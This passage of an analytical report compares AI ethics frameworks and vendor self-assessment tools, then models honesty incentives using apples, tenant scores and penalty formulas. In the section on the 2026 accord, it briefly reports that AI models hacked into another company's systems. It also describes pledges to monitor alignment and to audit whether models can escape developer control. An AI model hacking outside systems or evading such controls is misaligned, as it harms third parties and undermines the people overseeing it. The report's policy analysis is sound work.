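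UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. Under it, people should be told when an AI system has made or informed a decision. If the decision affects their rights and freedoms, they should be able to get the reasons for it and put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct it. This is arguably firmer than the Blueprint's opt-out, because a company cannot avoid it by deciding that a human is not "appropriate". A landlord could still argue that refusing one rental application does not affect anyone's rights. The Recommendation is also addressed mainly to governments, so much of its practical effect depends on whether they legislate.

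The High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines set seven requirements, including human oversight and accountability. Under the guidelines, people should be able to demand a suitable explanation when a system significantly affects their lives, and to choose to deal with a human where fundamental rights require it. Independent auditors should be able to examine any system that affects fundamental rights, and people should have an accessible route to redress when a system affects them unjustly.

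| | Blueprint | OECD | UNESCO | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | yes, naming who is responsible | yes, when people interact with AI | yes, when AI makes or informs a decision | yes, when people interact with AI |
| Explanation | yes, with the decision or soon after | where "feasible and useful" | yes, if rights or freedoms are affected | on demand, if the impact is significant |
| Human alternative | opt-out "where appropriate", plus a human fallback | no, only oversight by the operator | no opt-out, but a person who can correct the decision | where fundamental rights require it |
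| Independent evaluation | for three of the five principles | no | audits, but not necessarily by outsiders | yes, if fundamental rights are affected |
| Remedy | correction of the decision and its consequences | no, only information for a challenge | yes, for governments to ensure | yes, accessible redress |

All four frameworks would count as endorsing transparency and accountability, although the OECD's principles lack three of the five protections. The wording on notice also matters. An applicant who fills in a landlord's form may not be interacting with the scoring software, so a vendor could meet a narrow reading of the OECD's or the EU group's wording without anyone telling her about the score. That reading would not work under the Blueprint or UNESCO's text.

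None of the four frameworks includes a penalty. Two others that vendors often cite, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct and NIST's risk framework, are harder to compare on these terms because they are mostly about how a company manages risk internally.

Companies can also weaken a framework while helping to write it. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the EU expert group, wrote in *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that he had helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, including lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by governments. According to Metzinger, industry representatives objected, and the published text listed only "critical concerns". This is one member's account, but it describes how a testable statement can become vague before any vendor has to assess itself against it.

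### The unpublished testing framework

The voluntary frameworks of 2026 mostly cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave officials 60 days to design a framework for government testing of such models before release. The framework was supposed to define eligible models and give developers up to 30 days before public release to submit them.

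*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only companies that might take part would know the details. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among those that went to Washington that day to review a draft.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. There could be a reason for some secrecy, since publishing a test of hacking ability might help a developer prepare a model to pass it. Forlini found it unclear whether the White House had national security in mind or simply did not want outside input. Either way, if a developer announced that its model had passed, the public would not know what criteria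 it had met without seeing the framework.

The order also states that the framework is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This description probably understates the pressure on developers. In the same month, the government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market. It then worked with the company on security before the models became available again. A developer that has seen this happen to a competitor may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test. The government may therefore be able to enforce its wishes on frontier developers fairly well, even though the public cannot verify what the developers did.

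### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

Over the summer, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, and Anthropic confirmed three similar cases involving its own models. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed their accord with President Trump. Its title, according to Duball, is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It has four points:

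- Each company will adopt internal controls that monitor what a model can do and its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends).
- Each will give its oversight staff enough authority to make sure that models do not hack into technical systems.
- Each will have an outside party assess these arrangements.
- An independent committee of its board will review internal progress reports on the controls.

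The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies later agreed on some with the White House's AI task force, and the administration published them on 3 December in a post on X. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* and names SpaceX as the sixth signatory, whereas Duball named xAI (Elon Musk runs both companies). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and should "aim to hold" a meeting of its independent board committee.

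The dates are an improvement because it is clear whether a company has an auditor on 31 December, but they are weak evidence of how good the audit will be. Stan pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The standards due in January are the companies' own, so an auditor could report full compliance with a standard that was too low. A company that aims to hold a board meeting but never holds one has arguably kept its promise.

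The accord and its deadlines have no announced penalty for noncompliance, although LaCasse described the deadlines as binding. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called the commitments "voluntary on behalf of the industry". President Trump called them "morally binding" and gave two reasons to expect compliance: the companies have a great deal to lose if something goes wrong, and "they're really going to be policing each other".

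The first reason is somewhat persuasive for failures that everyone can see, such as a model breaking into another company, but much less so for a weak internal control that has not yet caused an accident. The second is harder to believe. Competitors cannot inspect each other's models or internal reports, even though they have a motive to expose each other. Nvidia also sells chips to other signatories, so it has a reason not to accuse them.

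Reactions divided mostly over whether the accord was a first step or a substitute for law. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Nvidia's Jensen Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more guarded, saying ways to address the risks were still under discussion. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

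Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejected the approach. He argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm, because the public suffers the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. The accord does not rule out any of these, and Zuckerberg's remark suggests that at least one signatory expects more to follow. But Duball described it as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continued to oppose, so the companies may be working under it for some time.

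### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles are much broader. They are named after the Scottish estate where King Charles III met AI leaders in September. The Ditchley Foundation then developed the text in confidential talks with participants, according to *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026).

Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headings. Several concern people who use AI or are affected by it. AI must serve human beings and the environment, it should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design", and its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly. It can and should expand fulfilling work and improve education for the young and disadvantaged. Other headings concern those who control the technology. Prudence at the frontier is "common sense", power should not be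 unaccountable, and human accountability must hold "where stakes are ultimate". One heading calls AI an essential engine of progress but sets no requirement, and another extends the principles to the physical world.

Thesis9 includes a practical implication that anyone facing one of the gravest decisions involving AI should be able to appeal to a person. Its examples are health, justice, education and security. Like the Blueprint's list of sensitive domains, it does not name housing. These are only examples, so housing could still be included, but a landlord could argue that a refused tenancy is not grave enough. The appeal also covers less than the Blueprint's human fallback, which is available to anyone who wants to contest a system's effect on them.

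It is not entirely clear who has promised what. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, called Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation, which ran the process, describes people from these companies as participants who contributed to the principles. George Osborne of OpenAI said that the company "welcomed" them, which does not necessarily mean it agreed to follow them. Thesis9 found no body that checks compliance.

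ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the principles an "important initiative" and Tim Berners-Lee, inventor of the World Wide Web, called them "timely". Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, also welcomed them, but said engineers would still have to put them into practice by deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and by testing and monitoring systems as they change.

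Thesis9 was more sceptical. It described the text as closer to a code of values that companies had helped to draft, and expected users to notice little difference in the short term. It did see one benefit, which is that campaigners and journalists can point to the contradiction if a company that endorsed the principles later removes any route to a human appeal. This criticism is strongest when the endorsement is clear, so the uncertainty over signatures weakens it.

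Britain hopes to go further with a proposed international agreement on AI called the Manchester Compact. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants world leaders to endorse it at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

### Who would benefit if the companies kept their promises

Of the five protections in the table, the Joint Commitment offers only independent evaluation, and that evaluation covers the developer's control of its models. If every signatory kept all its promises and a screening vendor built its tenant score on one of their models, the developer would watch the model for signs of hacking, an auditor would examine the controls, and the board committee would read the reports. Applicants would still get no notice, explanation or appeal, and nobody would have to check whether the score rejects voucher holders more often than other applicants.

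The task force that oversees the accord, chaired by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, has similar priorities. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The third might cover people harmed by automated decisions, but the other two do not suggest that these people are the main concern. Two senators who wrote to Clayton in November also focused on AI-enabled cyberattacks, asking for better defensive tools and security standards for autonomous agents.

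Supporters could fairly answer that the pledges address a different and perhaps larger danger. A model that can hack a bank or a hospital threatens the applicant along with everyone else, and a notice from her landlord would not protect her from that. The Blueprint's principle of safe and effective systems also addresses some of this danger, so it would be wrong to treat controlling models and protecting individuals as competing aims.

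They need different evidence, though. An audit of whether a model can escape its developer's control does not show how a vendor trained a scoring model on eviction records, or what a landlord tells rejected applicants. Of the 2026 texts, only the Dumfries House Principles include anything the applicant could request herself, and she would have to request it from a landlord and a vendor who took no part in writing the principles.

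## How a vendor assesses itself against principles

A vendor can assess itself against principles using one of several published instruments. The best known are a checklist from the EU, a risk framework from NIST, a testing toolkit from Singapore, a set of questions from the OECD, and an industry questionnaire with its own public registry. The vendor supplies the answers in all of them. They differ in what evidence the vendor must produce, whether anyone scores it, and whether a customer or a rejected applicant can read it.

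### The EU's 2020 checklist

The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI published the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) in July 2020. It turned the seven requirements in the group's 2019 guidelines into questions that an organisation could answer about its own system. The group recommended that a team of developers, lawyers, managers and the staff who would use the system answer them together, since no one person was likely to know all the answers.

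Many of ALTAI's questions begin "Did you", and a yes can mean very little. For example, a vendor could truthfully say it had made sure that independent third parties can audit its system, even if no auditor had ever looked at it. An online version turned the answers into a chart of the seven requirements, with recommendations for improvement. The organisation did not have to attach documents or show the chart to anyone. ALTAI could help a conscientious team notice what it had forgotten, but a customer could not tell a careful assessment from a hasty one.

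ALTAI is now mainly of historical interest, because the expert group's mandate has ended and the EU has passed a binding AI Act. Later instruments kept its method of deriving questions from principles and letting the organisation answer them, but added documents, technical tests or publication.

### The NIST framework and its profiles

NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. That version is still current, but NIST is revising it, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. Following the framework can help a company's legal defence in some US states.

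NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out four functions:

- **Govern:** the organisation writes its policies, assigns responsibility and trains its staff.
- **Map:** it describes what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm, and makes an initial decision about whether to go ahead.
- **Measure:** it chooses metrics, tests the system before and after launch, and documents the results.
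- **Manage:** it ranks the risks, decides what to do about each, and plans for monitoring, incidents and shutting the system down.

The functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each worded as an outcome. A team assessing a tenant score might start by recording under Map that landlords will use it to reject people. The team would then test error rates under Measure and decide under Manage whether they are low enough to continue with the project.

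The organisation has wide discretion at each step. NIST states that the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and that organisations may select among the categories. Under one subcategory, the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. A vendor that found its score rejected voucher holders twice as often as other applicants would meet this subcategory by documenting the finding. Under other subcategories, it would then prioritise and respond to the problem, but it could respond by accepting the risk, and it sets its own risk tolerance.

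The framework is similarly flexible about independence. Regular assessments should involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors", so a colleague from another team is enough. The framework also calls for processes that let affected people report problems and contest outcomes, and for monitoring plans that include "appeal and override". This is close to the Blueprint's human fallback, but NIST doesn't specify how quickly anyone should respond or whether the reviewer's decision must be applied to every copy of the record.

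An organisation can apply the framework to a particular product by writing a profile. NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) gives hiring and fair housing profiles as examples. A profile can describe either the current state of risk management or a target state, and comparing the two shows the organisation what it still has to do. The *NIST AI RMF Profile Template* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tells writers to make clear which kind they are producing. A customer should also check which kind a vendor has written, because a target profile describes what the vendor hopes to do.

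NIST's recent profile work has covered other subjects, with a generative AI profile published in July 2024 and a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile in April 2026. A tenant-screening vendor would probably have to write its own profile, and no NIST office would receive or grade it. The vendor can publish the profile, show it to selected customers or keep it private.

The revision may change what a claim to follow the framework means. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the instruction is to remove references to misinformation and climate change as well as diversity, equity and inclusion. One of the 19 categories is about workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, so it is an obvious candidate for removal. The instruction does not name fairness testing. Once a new version appears, a vendor will need to say which version it used.

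### AI Verify

Singapore's AI Verify requires more evidence. The government launched it as a pilot in May 2022 and made the toolkit open source in June 2023. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists 11 principles, including transparency, explainability, fairness, data governance, and human agency and oversight. The latest listed version, dated 29 May 2025, extended the framework to generative AI.

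Each principle has desired outcomes, processes that should achieve them, and documents showing that the company carried out those processes. Under the fairness principle, for example, a tenant-screening vendor might have to choose a measure of fairness and explain the choice. Its evidence could be a dated memo that compares the options and records who approved the decision. A memo can be wrong or written for show, but unlike a ticked box, it gives a later auditor something specific to ask for.

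For conventional models, such as one that scores applicants, the toolkit also includes software tests of fairness, explainability and robustness. A robustness test can measure how far accuracy falls when someone slightly alters the input data. These results are harder to fake than a description of good practice, but the vendor runs the tests and normally chooses the data. A vendor that tests its model only on applicants with long credit histories would probably get a better result than landlords will see in practice.

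A company that completes the process checks in the online tool can generate a summary report of how its practices align with the framework. It can use the report to find weaknesses or to reassure customers. The foundation also intends the framework for external auditors, so the company can reuse the evidence from its self-assessment in a later independent check.

Singapore developed AI Verify in consultation with companies that included Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the bank DBS. Their input probably made the processes more practical. It also means some companies can assess themselves against a framework they helped to shape.

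### What companies reported under the Hiroshima code

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that December. According to a Canadian government guide, ISED's *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)*, a set of guiding principles covers the basic considerations, the code recommends actions for putting them into practice, and the OECD's reporting framework contains questions about whether and how an organisation follows the code.

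The OECD opened the reporting framework in February 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes 39 questions in seven sections: risk evaluation, risk management and security, transparency about systems, organisational governance, labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and wider human interests. Organisations answer in their own words and at any length. The OECD publishes the reports, so unlike an ALTAI chart, they let anyone compare a company's answers with its conduct.

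By late November 2025, 24 organisations had reported. Nine were Japanese and seven American, and 18 of the 24 had at least 250 employees. Even among the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework, fewer than half had filed a report.

The reports are difficult to compare. They run from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with information about particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Some wrote as developers and others as deployers. About a third linked extensively to outside material. Some gave links instead of answers, and the linked pages may change after the report is filed.

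Verification is a bigger problem. Bogen and colleagues found that most answers remained general even when they were relatively detailed. Most organisations did not clearly separate practices already in use from those they were planning or trying out. They described safety evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. A reader can therefore learn that a company says it has a testing programme, but not whether the tests found anything.

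The questions are partly at fault, because many in effect ask whether an organisation does something, and companies answered accordingly. On privacy, they tended to confirm that they had policies but gave little detail about, for example, how they hide personal information in training data. Large developers of general-purpose models had the staff to say more, yet some gave less specific answers than smaller companies and pointed to their own policy documents. Bogen and colleagues suggest that competition and exposure to regulators shaped these choices.

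The Brookings Institution, which published the analysis with the Center for Democracy and Technology, discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon are donors, and one co-author has since joined Amazon Web Services. These ties are unlikely to explain the analysis's criticism of vague reporting. Its more favourable finding, that reporting helped companies clarify responsibilities and find gaps internally, deserves somewhat more caution because it relies heavily on participants' self-reports.

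Two earlier analyses also drew on organisations that had chosen to take part. The OECD summarised the practices in the first 20 reports. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participants, some of whom objected to the researchers' proposal to score or rank the reports. The objection is understandable, since a company could score lower for being candid about its weaknesses. Without scores, though, a company with strong practices has trouble showing that it is better than a company with weaker practices and a well-written report.

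It is also unclear who reads the reports. In a survey of people working on AI by Bogen and colleagues, about half of the 110 respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn and professional mailing lists, so the wider public probably knows less. They recommend that organisations state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who the auditor was, when the audit took place, and what it found. Adding these details would be a modest change to the form, and readers would learn much more from them than from another page of policy.

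### The Cloud Security Alliance questionnaire

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, runs the STAR Registry, where providers of cloud and AI services publish security assessments, mainly for corporate buyers. The AI assessments are based on the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of safeguards. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 areas, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026).

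The vendor answers questions about these controls in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), the current edition, released on 23 June 2026. One question, for example, is whether the vendor reviews its audit policies every year. The questionnaire has a section for justifying each answer and providing evidence. The vendor then submits the completed questionnaire, and the Alliance publishes a listing once the vendor has met the requirements.

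Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* calls self-assessment Level 1 and states that it involves no third-party audit, whereas Level 2 involves an independent assessment. Unfortunately, the description of some Level 1 benefits uses the word "certification", which a buyer could easily take to mean that a third party had checked the vendor.

A buyer also has to check which questionnaire a vendor completed. In October 2025, Cloud Security Alliance's *Filling in the AI‑CAIQ* (2025) named version 1.0.2 as the edition the registry accepted, so older listings may not cover the current controls. Some AI companies are listed under the general cloud questionnaire instead. For example, the Level 1 entry in Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Dedicated Inference, Managed APIs, Training* (2026) rests on yes, no and not-applicable answers about cloud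 controls, although the listing's name suggests a service for training and running AI models.

The Cloud Security Alliance offers a service called Valid-AI-ted that uses a large language model to grade each of a vendor's answers against the Alliance's guidance. When it announced the service, the Alliance acknowledged that Level 1 answers to its cloud questionnaire "vary widely" in quality and that customers had to interpret them. The service began with the cloud questionnaire, as SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing* (2025) reported, and now covers the AI questionnaire. The vendor receives the detailed scores privately, can revise and resubmit its answers, and gets a badge for its listing if it passes.

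This should remove many blank or evasive answers. The Alliance goes further and says a pass gives assurance that the provider "achieved a robust security baseline". That follows only if the answers are true, and a model that reads the answers cannot inspect the vendor's servers. A vendor could raise its grade by improving its security or by describing the same security better, and the public badge would not show which it had done.

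At Level 1, a vendor can describe in a paragraph how it develops its models securely, but an audit of that process involves much more. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) directs auditors to obtain a full inventory of models and compare it with training logs, in case the company left some out. They then select a sample and confirm that each model went through bias assessments and adversarial testing before release.

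A good result here also doesn't mean that a vendor has followed another framework. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) compared its 247 controls with NIST's framework and generative AI profile, and found no gap for 18, a partial gap for 119 and a full gap for 110. The Alliance considers this normal, because NIST intentionally leaves out detailed security measures. But a vendor that uses its STAR listing to claim that it follows NIST would need much more evidence.

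Small deployers may be the buyers least able to notice these differences. ISED advises them that choosing services "already recognized for trustworthy AI" can save the effort of evaluating each system. This is sensible if the recognition involved an independent check. If it came from a Level 1 listing, the buyer may be relying on the vendor's unchecked opinion of itself.

| Instrument | Evidence | Scoring | Who can read it | Current version |
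|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | the organisation's answers | a chart of seven requirements | whoever the organisation shows | July 2020, now historical |
| NIST framework | the organisation's own records | none | whoever the organisation shows | 1.0 (2023), under revision |
| AI Verify | documents and software tests | test results and a summary report | whoever the company shows | May 2025 |
| Hiroshima reports | written answers, often with links | none | anyone | launched February 2025 |
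| Cloud Security Alliance, Level 1 | answers with justifications | optional automated grade | anyone who looks up the listing | 1.1 (June 2026) |

### One product with three scores

The result of a self-assessment can depend heavily on what counts as evidence. Suppose a vendor wants to report how well its résumé-ranking tool meets the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. It writes four criteria for each of the five principles, 20 in all.

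For safe and effective systems, the vendor can take ideas from *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. That paper recommends that developers report which groups a system might affect, how they collected the data, and how the system performed in testing before and during deployment. Most of this is information that the vendor already holds. The criteria for notice and human fallback are harder because they depend partly on what employers do:

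| Criterion | Vendor's answer | Published support |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice and explanation** | | |
| Applicants see a notice before the tool ranks their résumés | yes | standard contract requires employers to show one |
| The notice names the vendor and the employer using the tool | yes | sample notice names both |
| Rejected applicants get the main reasons for their ranking with the decision | yes | none |
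| Tests show that these reasons match what determined the ranking | no | none |
| **Human alternatives and fallback** | | |
| Applicants can have a person read their résumé instead | yes | none |
| Those who choose this hear back as soon as other applicants | no | none |
| A trained person reviews contested rankings and can change them | yes | none |
| A corrected ranking replaces the old one in every system that stores it | yes | none |

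A published document counts as support here if it gives an outsider some reason to believe the vendor's answer. This test is fairly generous. For example, the standard contract shows that employers are supposed to display a notice, but some may not do so. Nobody other than the vendor has confirmed its answers on any of these eight criteria.

For the other three principles the vendor has better evidence. It answers yes to all 12 criteria, and published documents support nine of them. An outside laboratory has repeated two of its performance tests, a university team has confirmed one result on discrimination, and a customer has checked that the vendor deletes data on time. The full count is:

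| Principle | Vendor answers yes | Published documents support | Someone else has confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Algorithmic discrimination protections | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Data privacy | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Notice and explanation | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Human alternatives and fallback | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total out of 20** | **18 (90%)** | **11 (55%)** | **4 (20%)** |

The same product scores 90%, 55% or 20%. It fails if a buyer requires documented support under every principle, because it has none for human fallback.

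None of these percentages is an estimate of how many criteria the product meets. If the outside checks were sound and the vendor was honest about its two noes, the true number could be anything from 4 to 18. An unconfirmed answer may well be correct. The vendor's marketing department will prefer to quote 90%, but a reader who sees only that number cannot tell that outsiders have confirmed just 4 of the 18 yeses.

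A vendor can raise its score further by marking criteria "not applicable". Suppose it decides that human fallback is the employer's job and removes the four criteria for that principle. It now answers yes to 15 of 16, or 94%, and documents support 11 of 16, or 69%. The product also passes the rule it failed before, because each of the four remaining principles has some documented support, yet it is no easier for an applicant to have a person look at her résumé. The vendor may be right that employers control the appeal process, but then it should say in its statement that it has not assessed that principle.

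Equal weighting also gives a vendor as much credit for printing its name on a notice as for proving that the reasons given to applicants are accurate, though the first is far easier. A vendor trying to raise its total therefore has reason to start with the easy criteria. Different weights could correct this, but somebody would have to choose them, and if the vendor does so after seeing its results, the total becomes even less informative. It would be better to publish the answers and evidence for each criterion and leave out the total. A buyer worried about unfair rejections could then go straight to the relevant criteria.

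### Whether the tools themselves are sound

Honest answers to a self-assessment are not much use if the test is poor. For *Risky Analysis* (2023), Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, an American research group, reviewed 18 AI governance tools, mostly from governments and international organisations. More than 38% of the tools mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one measure that Kaye and Dixon considered faulty for the purpose.

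One of these measures was the four-fifths rule. US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate for one group below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. If the résumé tool puts forward 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio is 76%, which would call for an investigation. If it puts forward 41% of women, the ratio is 82% and the tool passes, although women still do noticeably worse. The guidelines say that smaller differences can also matter. The World Privacy Forum objected mainly to tools that apply the rule in other countries or to decisions unrelated to employment. An American résumé-screening vendor would be using the rule in its original setting, but a pass still does not prove that the tool is fair.

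The other measures were SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for estimating which inputs influenced a model's output. Both can mislead, for example when inputs such as income and address are correlated and the method has to divide the influence between them. AI Verify's toolkit for conventional models includes SHAP, which a developer can reasonably use to look for mistakes in a model. But a vendor might also tell rejected applicants that the estimate is the true reason for their rejection, the kind of explanation the Blueprint's validity requirement was meant to prevent.

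The 38% figure comes from a small sample and includes tools that only mention a measure, which is much less serious than building one into a test. It also dates from 2023, before the latest version of AI Verify. Still, most vendors would assume that a tool with a government's name on it uses sound methods, and the World Privacy Forum found good reason to check that assumption.

The organisations behind these tools often claim less for them than a vendor might. AI Verify's developers have said that it does not set ethical standards and that a tested system may still carry risks or biases. NIST's framework partly addresses the World Privacy Forum's criticism, because one subcategory calls for organisations to evaluate whether their own metrics and testing processes are effective. Another calls for them to document any risk they cannot measure. A vendor that took both seriously might well discover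 that its fairness test was poor. NIST leaves it to the vendor to decide what to do next and whether to tell customers.

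## Theory: when an unchecked self-assessment can be believed

A vendor has an obvious reason to hide a serious flaw in its product, but in models that two economists published in 1981, sellers reveal even bad news because buyers would assume something worse if they said nothing. These models apply only if buyers can check what a seller claims, and most statements about following AI principles are too vague to check.

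### Claims that buyers can check

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a seller of apples in boxes that hold up to 100. The seller may stay silent about the number in a box but may not lie. A buyer who sees no label should assume the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by writing "at least three" on the box.

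The same reasoning applies to five vendors of tenant scores whose products have a quality of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. Each vendor knows its own quality. Buyers know only the range, and they pay according to the quality they expect. If all five stay silent, buyers expect the average, which is 60, so the vendor at 100 does better by publishing its result. The average of the other four is 50, so the vendor at 80 publishes too. The average of the remaining vendors then falls to 40, so the vendor at 60 publishes, and then to 30, so the vendor at 40 publishes. Buyers can then work out that the silent vendor is at 20. Economists call this unravelling.

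Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who may withhold facts but not misstate them. In another version of the model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A buyer could read the résumé-ranking vendor's documents this way. The documents supported 11 of the 20 criteria but none of those on human fallback, so a sceptical buyer would assume the vendor's human fallback is poor.

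If this argument held for AI products, a law against false statements would largely remove the need for governments to require disclosure. But it assumes that buyers know the vendor has the information. As *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* points out, unravelling stops when buyers are unsure of this. Suppose there are ten vendors, two at each level of quality, and one of each pair has never tested its product. The five untested vendors have nothing to publish. The tested vendors at 40 and 20 gain by staying silent too, because buyers can't tell them from the untested vendors, and the average quality of the seven silent vendors is about 51. A vendor that expects a bad result also has a reason not to run the test.

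Another problem in tenant screening is that the landlord buys the score, not the applicant. A landlord who mainly wants the rent on time may not pay more for a score that treats voucher holders fairly, in which case the fairest vendor would gain nothing by proving that its score is the fairest.

### Claims that nobody can check

If buyers cannot check claims and lying carries no penalty, a vendor whose product rates 20 can claim 100 as easily as one whose product rates 100. All five vendors claim 100, so buyers learn nothing from the claims and expect 60 from everyone. They therefore pay too much for the worst product and too little for the best. A vendor that spends more to make a better product may stop doing so or leave the market.

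Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". Patients cannot easily verify this, mainly because the doctor has not explained what "best" means. A vendor's claim that it follows the Blueprint is hard to verify for the same reason. A claim that rejection rates for two named groups differ by less than two percentage points is easier to verify, like the number of apples in a box, provided somebody can get the data.

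Sellers can sometimes offer a warranty instead. In Grossman's example, a lawyer who cannot prove her skill can charge $10,000 if she wins and $1,000 if she loses. In his model, buyers should distrust any seller who offers less than a full warranty. A screening vendor could similarly promise to pay a landlord's costs if a court finds that its score discriminated. This would be more informative than a claim on its website, but landlords can also cause discrimination by misusing a score, so even a good vendor has reason to limit its promise. Rejected applicants may also never learn that they have grounds to sue.

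### How large a penalty has to be

In practice, a regulator or auditor might check some vendors some of the time. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats breaking a rule as a decision that weighs the gain against the expected punishment. Applied to self-assessment, honesty pays when

p × d × F > g

where p is the chance that someone checks the claim, d is the chance that the check detects a falsehood, F is the penalty and g is the gain from overclaiming.

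Suppose a vendor would gain $2 million in sales by overclaiming. The chance of a check is 5% (p), a check detects half of all false claims (d), and the penalty is $10 million. The expected penalty is $0.25 million, so overclaiming leaves the vendor $1.75 million better off on average. To deter overclaiming, the penalty would have to exceed $80 million, or the chance of being caught (p × d) would have to rise from 2.5% to more than 20%.

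| Case | p | d | F | Expected penalty | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05 | 0.5 | $10 million | $0.25 million | no |
| The check never misses | 0.05 | 1 | $10 million | $0.5 million | no |
| The penalty triples | 0.05 | 0.5 | $30 million | $0.75 million | no |
| Someone checks half of all vendors | 0.5 | 0.5 | $10 million | $2.5 million | yes |
| The penalty is nine times as large | 0.05 | 0.5 | $90 million | $2.25 million | yes |

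Enormous penalties can make up for rare checks only within limits, although the formula seems to favour this combination because checks are expensive and fines are not. A start-up worth $15 million cannot pay $90 million, and US regulators have settled several cases over false AI claims for less than $1 million. If every false claim brings the same fine, a vendor that exaggerates a little faces no extra penalty for exaggerating a lot. Checkers also make mistakes that make honesty less attractive. If a check wrongly condemns an honest vendor 10% of the time, the expected penalty for lying exceeds that for honesty by only $0.2 million. The value of d depends partly on who pays the checker, which researchers have studied in a randomised trial of auditors.

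The model also leaves out reputation. Losing customers after a scandal adds to F, possibly by more than any fine, but only if customers hear about the scandal and care. Nor does the model account for the different interests of people within a company. An engineer who talks to a journalist raises p. A sales manager with a quarterly target gets a bonus from the overclaim, while the company pays the fine years later. Some vendors sincerely believe a false claim because their test was poor. A larger penalty might lead them to test more carefully, or only to have a lawyer make the claim vaguer.

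### Why weak performers may join

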